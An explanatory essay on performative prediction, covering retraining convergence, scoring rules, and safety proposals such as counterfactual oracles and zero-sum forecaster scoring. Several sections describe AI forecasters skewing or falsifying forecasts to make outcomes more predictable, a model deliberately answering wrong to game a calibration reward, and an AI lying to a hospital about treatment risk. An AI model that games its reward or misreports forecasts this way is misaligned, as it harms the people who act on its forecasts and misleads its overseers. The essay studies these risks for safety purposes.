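When old data stop describing how people behave, machine-learning engineers usually collect new data and retrain the model. But if the model itself caused the change, the retrained model may change people's behaviour again, and this cycle may continue indefinitely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when repeated retraining converges. Most later work in the area uses the paper's definitions, which brought into machine learning the problem that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had studied.

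### The distribution map

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the error of a model with numerical parameters θ on a data point z. For a bank, z might be a loan applicant's finances and whether the applicant later defaulted. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced the fixed source with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. If the bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also close some credit lines to look safer, which changes their recorded finances but perhaps not their chance of defaulting. The distribution map covers both effects. Unlike the response function R in the 1954 theorem, which maps one number to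 another, D maps a model to the distribution of a whole population's data.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula, because choosing θ changes both the predictions and the data that will be used to grade them. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

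- θ is performatively stable if no other model θ′ has a lower average loss on D(θ).
- θ is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower average loss on its own data, D(θ′).

Engineers who deploy a stable model and retrain it get the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, but retraining it may produce a different model.

The framework also measures how strongly the data respond to the model's parameters. The map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance changes the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which treats them as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

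### When retraining settles down

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video platform that forecasts how long visitors will watch a video. Part of the watch time depends on the video's quality, and the rest on how prominently the platform displays it in response to the forecast.

Suppose the average watch time is 10 minutes plus half the forecast. Without any promotion, visitors watch for 10 minutes, so the first model forecasts 10. Deploying it raises the average to 15, so the retrained model forecasts 15. That raises the average to 17.5, and the next rounds give 18.75 and 19.375. The forecasts approach 20, and each round halves the remaining gap. A forecast of 20 is correct once deployed because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

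The central theorem of the 2020 paper generalises this example. It requires the loss function to be γ-strongly convex, which means that the loss curves upward around its lowest point with a curvature of at least γ. It also requires the loss to be β-smooth, so that moving a data point by some distance changes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters) by at most β times that distance. If

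ε < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to it by a factor of at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2. The sensitivity in the video example is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, which matches the halving.

The proof compares the results of retraining from two models, θ and θ′. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the best model on the data D(θ).

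1. By sensitivity, the two sets of data, D(θ) and D(θ′), differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. G(θ′) is the best model on D(θ′), so the average gradient at G(θ′) is zero on those data. Switching to D(θ) changes this gradient by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖, because the loss is smooth.
3. On D(θ), the best model is G(θ). By strong convexity, the gradient at any other model is at least γ times that model's distance from G(θ). Therefore γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖.

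Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below one, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model.

Retraining can fail when each forecast minute adds a minute or more of watching. If each adds 1.5 minutes, the forecasts run 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and keep growing until they reach the length of the video. The equation's only solution is −20 minutes, which is not a possible watch time. If each forecast minute adds exactly one minute, the forecasts run 10, 20, 30 and so on, and no fixed point exists.

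A weak response isn't enough by itself to make retraining converge either. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which the loss is the outcome times the parameter, so it is linear in the parameter, which must lie between −1 and 1. If the outcome is one hundredth of the deployed parameter, deploying 1 produces a slightly positive outcome, and retraining picks −1. That makes the outcome slightly negative, so the next round picks 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. Squared error avoids this problem because it is strongly convex.

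Hardt shows that engineers can stabilise forecasts under a strong positive response by penalising large forecasts. In the case where each forecast minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing, adding the square of the forecast to the squared error makes each new forecast half what it would otherwise have been. The forecasts then converge to 20 minutes, but a forecast of 20 produces an average of 40 minutes of viewing, twice the forecast. The model can still rank videos, because one that people would watch for 5 minutes without promotion gets a forecast of 10, half that of the better video, which is the correct ratio. This is enough for a platform that only needs to know which video is better, but not for an analyst who has to say how likely a disaster is.

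Hardt also describes a shortcut for calculating the stable forecast from two rounds of retraining. In the first example, the forecasts 10, 15 and 17.5 rise by 5 and then by 2.5, so the response is 2.5/5, or 0.5. The part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast is 15 − 0.5 × 10, or 10, so the stable forecast is 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20. This works only if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds. If the audience's tastes are also drifting, the ratio reflects both the drift and the response to the forecast.

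When no single model is stable, engineers can choose at random among several. Farina and Perdomo proved that, for any distribution map, choosing at random among all the models produced by a "no-regret" method is approximately stable. The average error of such a method is eventually about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, the usual way of training models by small corrections, is a no-regret method for convex losses, which may help to explain why feedback loops in practice don't always escalate.

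### A stable forecast may not be the most accurate

An analyst publishes the probability p that a region's budget oversight will fail. Higher forecasts lead councils to give up on their human reviewers, so the probability of failure after publication is 0.2 + 0.4p. The fixed point is 1/3, where the published forecast equals the resulting probability of failure. Repeated retraining would converge to it because any change in the forecast changes the probability of failure by only 0.4 times as much.

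If the event has probability q, the average squared error of a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.4p gives

average squared error = 0.2 + 0.2p².

At the fixed point, the error is 0.222. If the analyst forecasts 0, the error is 0.200, the lowest possible. The forecast of 0 is false, because oversight still fails 20% of the time. It does better than the true forecast of 33% because an event with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 33% chance, and this outweighs the error added by getting the probability wrong. In the video example, however, 20 minutes is both stable and optimal if the forecast moves the average watch time but not the spread around it.

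Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the gap between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how much the loss can change when the outcome changes. In the analyst's case L is 1, ε is 0.4 and γ is 2, so the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.4, and they differ by 0.33. The bound shrinks with ε, so a stable model is nearly optimal when predictions have little influence.

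When the forecast has more influence on the outcome, the stable forecast can be the least accurate one. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6p. The theorem still applies, and retraining converges to 0.5. But the average squared error is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is highest at 0.5 and lowest at 0 and 1, where it is 0.20. Oversight fails 20% of the time if the analyst publishes 0 and 80% of the time if the analyst publishes 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and looked for conditions under which engineers can minimise performative risk directly.

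Data from a stable model do not reveal the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient will almost certainly die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital's records then support the prediction, and a model retrained on them would make the same prediction.

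### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering performative risk. If φ is the model now in use, the risk of a new model θ is

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)].

The first term measures the new model's error under present conditions. Machine learning normally tries to lower this term, which is called learning. The bracket measures how much the error changes because deploying the model changes the data, and lowering it is called steering.

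With a response of 0.4, the analyst now publishes a forecast of 1/3, and oversight fails a third of the time. On present data, a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.333, which is 0.111 worse than the current forecast. But publishing 0 lowers the failure rate to 20%, which cuts the error by 0.133. The net improvement of 0.022 comes entirely from changing the region, not from learning anything about it.

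In this case steering also helps the region, because oversight fails less often. With a response of 0.6, however, the analyst has no reason based on accuracy to prefer a failure rate of 20% to one of 80%. How much anyone can gain by steering depends on their influence, which Hardt and colleagues measure as performative power.

Ordinary retraining fits a model to the latest data in each round and treats those data as fixed. This changes the world, but without favouring changes that make prediction easier, as a method that minimises performative risk would. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most papers in the area have aimed for stability, because optimality needs much stricter conditions. Stability may also be the safer target for forecasts of social harm.

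Optimality is harder to reach than stability because it depends on data that nobody has seen. Engineers can check that a model is stable by retraining it on current data, but to check that it is optimal they need to know how every other model would perform after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one search method that reduces the number of models to try. Suppose the analyst publishing 1/3 knows that the response is at most 0.4 and considers publishing 0.9. On present data, 0.9 has an error of 0.543. The change in the data could lower this by at most 0.4 × 0.567, or 0.227, so the error would be at least 0.316. The analyst can rule out 0.9 without publishing it, because 1/3 has a lower error. The same calculation can't rule out 0, which might have an error as low as 0.200.

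### Learning from data that the model has changed

Engineers often test a model on a small group before they release it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what such a test can show if both groups react to the predictions. In one of their examples, job centres in Bavaria predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and give those people training. If the training works, they find jobs, and the Bavarian data change. The German employment agency then wants to know how well a model trained on those data would work nationwide.

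In the worst case, people in the test group make the predictions come true while everyone else makes them false. The model then does very well in the test and fails after release. Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how much its performance can differ between the two, and these limits loosen as more people in the test group respond to the predictions. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

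They illustrate the size of the effect with German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their data within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the population error of a model retrained on the changed data would exceed its sample error by at most 0.30. Error is measured as logarithmic loss, on which a forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.69, so 0.30 is a wide margin. Only 0.01 of it comes from the limited sample size, and the other 0.29 comes from the changes to the data of just 3% of the people.

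In a second exercise, Rodemann and colleagues simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of a group, starting with those at highest risk, and assumed that the training always worked. The guarantee weakened as more people received training. Neither exercise measured how much accuracy a real employment agency would lose. The guarantee covers only the worst case, and measuring the actual loss would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

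Changed data also contain information about how people respond, which makes the trade-off less severe. In Hardt's video example, a developer can calculate exactly how strongly visitors react from two rounds of retraining. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the changed samples to estimate how many people will respond, while keeping the model trained on the original data for predictions. A developer who tested warnings about budget oversight in one region could do the same. The developer would still need the councils' plans from before the warning to measure how many wanted to delegate, but could use their later choices to measure how many listened to the warning.

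### Is this an optimisation problem?

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object that this literature treats performativity as a technical challenge to solve. They draw on fifteen years of applied work in government, where changing behaviour is often the whole purpose of a model. A police department that scores officers for risk of misconduct wants supervisors to step in and prevent it. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases with a model, the ranking determines which witnesses investigators interview, and so which cases become strong. De Unánue and Sobrino think such models should be judged by their effects, compared with what the institution was doing before. They think the right response to performativity is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". The people responsible for the institution must make the political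 decision about which effects to aim for, and revisit it as the model changes the system.

The analyst's case supports much of this. When forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate but publishing 1 leads to four times as many failures, accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Adding a penalty for each failure to the loss function would favour 0. But someone would still have to decide how large the penalty should be, and whether an analyst may tell councils that there is no danger when the risk is 20%.

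The contrast between engagement and equilibrium is too sharp, though. To choose sensibly between the two forecasts, an institution must know that one leads to a failure rate of 20% and the other to 80%, and working this out is a technical problem. De Unánue and Sobrino themselves rely on performative stability when they consider how to evaluate a model whose deployment changes the conditions of the evaluation. They say institutions should look for stable points, keep monitoring, and give some body the authority to revise the objectives. In a similarly practical proposal, Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works on the subject, sort models by how strongly predictions affect outcomes and how serious the effects are, and use the result to decide how much algorithmic or human intervention a model needs.

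The objection is strongest where the meaning of the outcome changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework leaves out what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people changes the categories. Budget oversight could similarly change in meaning. After ten years of AI reviews, councils might come to count an AI's approval as oversight, and official records would then show no failure. Someone still has to decide what counts as the outcome before a distribution map can describe how often it occurs.

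### From many predictions to one forecast about a society

The economists of the 1950s studied a central forecast about a whole market or election. In performative prediction, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and the aggregate changes because many people respond to their own predictions. The definitions of stability, optimality and steering apply to both cases, but the methods for finding a good model are much harder to transfer.

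The first difficulty is that a single region gives only one outcome per forecast, whereas a platform can observe thousands of visitors after each update. To estimate a failure probability of around one third to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 340 comparable regions that had all received the same forecast. Retraining would also require publishing several forecasts and waiting to see whether oversight failed after each, and a region that had lost its human reviewers could not simply start again.

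The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, regardless of what happened in between. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that the framework does not model how long people take to adapt. Drivers may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers may need years to work out how a bank's model treats them. Suppose the probability that oversight fails is now 0.6, and a forecast of 1/3 will eventually bring it down to 1/3, closing half the gap each year. The probability is 0.467 after one year, 0.4 after two and 0.367 after three. The forecast is at the fixed point from the start, but it is wrong for years. A "stateful" version of the framework accounts for this delay by letting new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. When developers have to learn from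 real deployments and people adapt slowly, finding a good model can take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

The retraining theorem also assumes limited sensitivity, meaning that small changes in a model have small effects. This fails if 80 AI instances all switch from helping to declining at the same forecast. Farina and Perdomo's randomised models don't need this assumption, but they need repeated deployments. Some versions of the framework also assume that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about them. That assumption fails in the councils' region, where each council's result depends on how many of the others delegate.

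Even for individual predictions, nobody seems to have measured a full distribution map in the real world. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that deployed a series of models and recorded the data that each produced. Such a study could be expensive or unethical, and it would cover only the models it deployed. Researchers instead use invented data, or take a real dataset and add an assumed response, such as loan applicants who change their finances when the benefit exceeds the cost. The theorems are correct under their assumptions, but there is little evidence about how large ε is for any real population.

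The framework is more useful for the parts of a social forecast that involve many similar cases. For example, a developer could observe whether hundreds of councils across many regions delegate after receiving a warning, and retrain the model as their behaviour changed. The resulting model could predict how many of the hundred councils would delegate under a given warning. However, retraining on the councils' choices would not show whether oversight fails when more than 60 of them delegate.

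## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy can steer outcomes

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how rewarding accuracy can go wrong, using the example of a hospital that gives extra care to every intensive-care patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, so only about 20% of these patients die and the forecast looks badly mistaken. A forecast of exactly 70% doesn't trigger the care, so about 90% die. That is close enough to 70% to earn the best available score, even though this forecast leads to the most deaths.

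Under repeated retraining, the forecasts would alternate across the threshold instead of settling on this one. An AI finds this forecast only if its training or reasoning accounts for how the forecast changes the outcome.

### Why the honest forecast stops scoring best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. The rule is proper if honest reports earn the highest average reward when the forecast has no influence. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which deducts the squared error used in the earlier examples. If the event has probability q, the average penalty for a forecast of p splits into two terms:

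average penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it falls from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to zero when the event is certain or impossible. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first term, by reporting honestly, but one who can influence the event can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

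Suppose higher forecasts make a region's councils give up on their human reviewers, so the probability that budget oversight fails is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast. The honest forecast is 0.30, which equals the probability it produces. Lowering the forecast to 0.29 lowers the probability of failure to 0.298. The squared gap between these two numbers adds only 0.00006 to the forecaster's expected squared error, while the lower variance of the outcome cuts it by 0.0008. The forecaster therefore scores better by forecasting below 0.30, and the expected score keeps improving until the forecast reaches 0.233, where oversight fails 28.7% of the time.

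Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem is general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report is the only best one when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. For every such rule, some responses have a single fixed point but give a higher score to a different report. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps when it is a probability of 0 or 1. The earlier analyst, who scored 0.200 with a false forecast and 0.222 with a true one, is therefore typical.

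They also proved that the forecast's influence limits the error. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − R(p) = slope of R × (p − 1/2),

so the error is at most half the slope. With a slope of 0.2, it can't exceed ten percentage points.

The formula also gives the direction of the error. If councils respond to warnings by keeping their reviewers, so that the probability of failure is 0.36 − 0.2p, the honest forecast is again 0.30. The best-scoring forecast is 0.329, which exaggerates the danger and lowers the probability of failure to 29.4%. If the same councils face a worse danger, with a probability of failure of 0.84 − 0.2p, the honest forecast is 0.70 and the best-scoring one is 0.671. Understating the danger now improves the forecaster's expected score but makes failure slightly more likely, because the scoring rule rewards making the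 outcome more certain, whether or not that outcome is harmful.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear functions for how the outcome probabilities respond to the forecast. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. They conclude that errors of more than 5–10% are common in this setting. However, the random functions gave forecasts a lot of influence, and real forecasts may have much less.

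When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a different proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But any rule that does this penalizes the same misreport far more at some probabilities than at others. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for a small misreport near two thirds and a few cents for the same misreport near one half, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. With three or more outcomes, such as oversight surviving, weakening or failing, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

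Even a rule that keeps forecasts close to fixed points rewards some fixed points more than others. The best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest. For the bank whose chance of a run could be 10%, 60% or 90%, this rules out 60%, but the forecaster could still choose 90% instead of 10%.

### Training that takes the outcome as given

Training usually changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that would have improved its score. Programmers can calculate that direction with or without the forecast's effect on the outcome. To leave the effect out, they can use a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity, here the outcome, as a constant. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes also leaves it out, because the outcome is already a fixed number in the data.

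Treutlein and Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, explain in a companion post why this leads to honest forecasts. Each training step holds the outcome constant and moves the forecast towards the probability it has just produced, so training settles only at a fixed point, where the two are equal. An analyst who published 0.233 would see failures 28.7% of the time, raise the forecast, and end up at 0.30.

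Small corrections can succeed where full corrections fail. With the steep response 1.25 − 1.5p, an analyst who closes only a fifth of the gap between forecast and outcome each time moves from 0.52 to 0.51, then to 0.505, and the forecast converges to 0.5.

When there are several fixed points, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which one training reaches, as with the bank run. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than a forecaster that chooses among fixed points to raise its score. A hospital or a council could still end up at a bad fixed point by accident.

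*Predictors as Agents*, an early online essay, argued that a powerful predictor would pick whichever fixed point was easiest to predict, even if its developers trained it only to predict. Its author later withdrew the argument. If a model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each prediction fulfils itself, A will make up 70% of its data and B 30%. Training then does not push the model towards B, even if B is easier to predict. The author still expects simpler fixed points to get more weight, because models learn simple patterns more easily.

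Steering can return if developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various forecasts and training strengthens the ones that earned higher rewards. If the forecasts influenced the outcomes, the rewards reflect that influence. In regions where the probability of failure is 0.24 + 0.2p, a forecast of 0.23 has a slightly lower average penalty than the honest 0.30, so training would gradually favour it. Selection can also favour steering. If a developer releases twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best record, the winner may be one that happened to make its surroundings more predictable. Hudson adds that a model trained only on historical data might learn to search for high-scoring forecasts and continue to do so once its forecasts have influence.

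Developers already use reinforcement learning to train forecasters. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a language model that learned to research prediction-market questions and forecast the answers, with a reward based on what happened. Its calibration error fell by 31%. If nobody acts on the forecasts a model makes in training, the reward cannot reinforce influence over outcomes. The model could learn to steer outcomes if a developer kept training it on events that its published forecasts had helped to shape.

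### Do trained language models steer?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether trained language models skew their forecasts to make the world easier to predict. The closest evidence is about models that forecast their own behaviour.

A model has a lot of control over whether its answer to a question is right. Some researchers have trained models to state their confidence in their answers, using only a calibration score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model could then get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. If it could answer correctly 60% of the time, an honest attempt with 60% confidence would have an average Brier penalty of 0.24, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would have none.

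Their solution adds one point for a correct answer, so the honest attempt earns 0.36 (0.6 − 0.24) and the deliberate mistake earns nothing. In their main experiment, calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone, while accuracy was similar (62.1% and 63.0%). They present deliberate mistakes as a risk and don't report a model making them.

The solution works because a model can't make its answer correct by misstating its confidence afterwards. Rewarding an AI if budget oversight survives would be riskier, because the AI might get the reward by exaggerating the danger.

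Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. This is a feedback effect, but nothing indicates that the training steered the behaviour towards being more predictable.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created a self-fulfilling forecast. It rewarded a model when its behaviour matched its own description of that behaviour, and training could change either one. A second model that read the descriptions improved from 36% to 92% at predicting which requests the first would refuse. Here the developers wanted the model to be predictable. The result makes it plausible that a reward for accurate forecasts could change what a model does as well as what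 it predicts.

A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could train two copies of a model to forecast events in a simulated region, show one copy's forecasts to simulated councils that react to them, and keep the other's hidden. If the first copy's forecasts moved away from the fixed point in the direction the formula gives, and the second copy's stayed honest, that would be good evidence of steering.

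### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle" (an oracle is an AI that only answers questions). A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone until the event is over, and the developers score the oracle only on those occasions. The rest of the time, people read the answer. Since no scored answer can influence the event, the oracle does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

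That warning is useful, but it doesn't predict what will happen after the councils read it. Where the response is 0.8 − 0.5p, the oracle would report 0.8, which stops being true once they do, and a council would have to work out the new outcome separately. The method also requires people to go without some warnings, which is hard to justify if the harm is serious or irreversible.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader separation between a predictor's training and the effects of its forecasts. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after it published a forecast. It can still predict the effects of publishing. When several different forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them by explicit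 criteria that people can audit.

This lets people inspect the choice of fixed point, though they still have to agree on the criteria. Later training runs may include the results of earlier forecasts as ordinary data, so some feedback remains. The proposal sets out requirements and a safety argument but not a finished training method. Its guarantee covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

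### Setting forecasters against each other

The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. An AI rewarded for accuracy might still mislead it. If the AI honestly reports a 90% risk without the care and 20% with it, the hospital gives the care, and the AI's average penalty is 0.16. If the AI keeps the first forecast but falsely reports a 95% risk with the care, the hospital withholds the care, and the average penalty is only 0.09. The hospital doesn't discover the lie because it never sees what the care would have done. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best.

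Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps every forecaster equally. If two AIs both say the risk is 95% if the hospital gives the care, each nets zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care, because under Hudson's main decision rule it considers only the most favourable forecast for each option. The honest AI's penalty is 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so the honest AI nets 0.56. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital takes the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Only zero-sum scores have this property, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

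Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, where a simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose an action. When the training calculation included the forecast's effect on that choice, ordinary training produced steering. The models became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy rose on both measures and the results kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model removed steering that it had already learned faster and more completely than just taking away the incentive to steer.

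Hudson built the incentive to steer into these experiments, so they don't show how often it would arise by itself. The theorems also assume that all the forecasters have the same information. If one AI knew little about what happens without extra care, its rival could gain by steering the hospital away from extra care. The list of options has to be detailed too, because if a council asks only what will happen if it "keeps human reviewers", a forecast could still influence how many it keeps.

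### Scoring the error without the unpredictability

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij drop the assumption that people choose the best-looking option. They prove that without this assumption, no ordinary scoring rule except trivial ones guarantees correct forecasts from a single forecaster, even if the correct forecast for each option doesn't depend on what the forecaster says.

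The proof constructs a decision maker who rewards a false forecast, this time about the option the decision maker actually chooses. Suppose option A leads to failure half the time and option B a tenth of the time, and a council picks B only if the forecast for B is exactly 20%. If the forecaster honestly says 10%, the council picks A and the forecaster's average penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely says 20%, the council picks B and the average penalty is 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10.

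Few councils behave like the one in this example, but it shows that a dishonest forecaster can score better by reducing the second term of the penalty, which measures unpredictability. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the first term, the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, which they call the divergence. In the example, the divergence is zero for the honest forecaster and 0.01 for the dishonest one.

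Nobody observes the true probability, so it takes several outcomes to estimate the divergence. If n similar regions receive the forecast p and a fraction m of them fail, the estimate is

(p − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that comes from chance. For a forecast of 0.30 and four failures in ten regions, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.027, or −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but on average the formula gives the true divergence, even with only two regions.

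This comes closest to rewarding only honesty. It doesn't help a forecaster choose among fixed points, since forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for the bank would all score a perfect zero. It also can't be used to score a forecast about a single event, such as the failure of oversight in the hundred councils' region.

### Forecasts of harm that depend on the forecaster

The AI instances in the councils' region can also influence the outcome by helping or declining to help. An AI rewarded in training for accurate forecasts could therefore score well by making either forecast come true, so its record alone would be weak evidence that its warnings are honest. A council should ask whether the developer ever rewarded the AI for outcomes that its own forecasts or conduct had influenced. If so, a warning that sounds sincere might be a product of that reward.

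Auditors with records from many regions could also look for signs of steering in the forecast errors. Where forecasts tend to fulfil themselves, steering makes them more extreme than the outcomes, like the forecast of 23% when oversight failed 29% of the time. It makes forecasts less extreme than the outcomes where they tend to defeat themselves, like the forecast of 33% when the failure rate was also 29%. Overconfidence alone would make forecasts too extreme in both kinds of region, so finding both errors would be a reason to suspect steering.

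## Many AI instances acting on the same forecast

The 80 AI instances in the region with the hundred councils may all decline because they share the same forecast, or all help because each expects the others to decline. If they all decline, oversight survives, but up to 60 councils go without a service they could have used safely.

### Declining at random

Ideally, exactly 20 instances would decline. Identical instances that can't communicate can't settle which 20, but each can decline at random with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.25, an average of 60 councils delegate.

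An average of 60 delegations is unsafe because the total would often exceed 60. If the instances choose independently, the total has a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 3.9, and more than 60 councils delegate about 46% of the time. To keep the total at or below 60 with roughly 98% confidence, each instance has to decline with a probability of about 0.36. An average of 51 councils then delegate, and the risk of failure is about 1.4%, but about nine councils go without a service they could safely have had.

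An instance that accounts for all the copies following this rule can correctly forecast a 1.4% chance of failure. The forecast is a fixed point only as long as no copy responds to the low number by helping more often.

### How correlation removes the margin

The calculation depends on the instances choosing independently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance when they don't. If N instances each help with probability p, and any two of their choices have a correlation of ρ, then

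variance of the number that help = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The correlation ρ is 0 for independent choices and 1 for choices that always match. Each instance contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each ordered pair of instances contributes ρp(1 − p). Eighty instances form 6,320 such pairs, so even a weak correlation can add a lot to the variance. The table below gives approximate results when each instance declines with probability 0.36. The two middle rows assume that the totals follow a bell curve.

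| Correlation | Standard deviation | Chance that more than 60 delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 38.4 | 64% |

The average is 51 delegations in every row. With a correlation of 1, the 80 instances in effect share a single random draw, so 64% of the time they all help. More caution can compensate for a weak correlation, but fewer councils then get the service. With a correlation of 0.1, the instances would have to decline about 60% of the time to be 98% safe, which leaves an average of 32 councils with the service. With a correlation of 1, they would have to refuse everyone 98% of the time.

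Copies of one model are likely to make correlated choices because they apply the same reasoning to nearly the same facts. Telling them to randomise may not be enough, since a model needs a source of randomness and copies may share the same source. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave copies the same identifier, and about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary software draw a separate random number for each instance.

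### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied a similar problem with almost the same numbers. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to a bar, modelled on El Farol in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

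Arthur simulated people whose forecasts differed. Each person had a random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60 without anyone organising it. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer, although individuals kept switching between rules.

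If everyone in Arthur's bar problem had the same set of rules, they would all pick the same one, so each week either 100 people or nobody would come. Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics*, found that much the same can happen when people start with different rules. In their simulations, each rule forecast attendance as a weighted sum of recent weeks' attendance, with randomly chosen weights, and each person used whichever of their rules best fitted the past. The more rules each person had, the closer everyone came to the single best fit, and in some simulations attendance swung between nobody and everybody. Each person's forecasts fitted past attendance better, but the group made worse use of the bar. Attendance became steadier when dissatisfied people could redraw how many rules they had and how far back they looked, which made the group more varied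 again.

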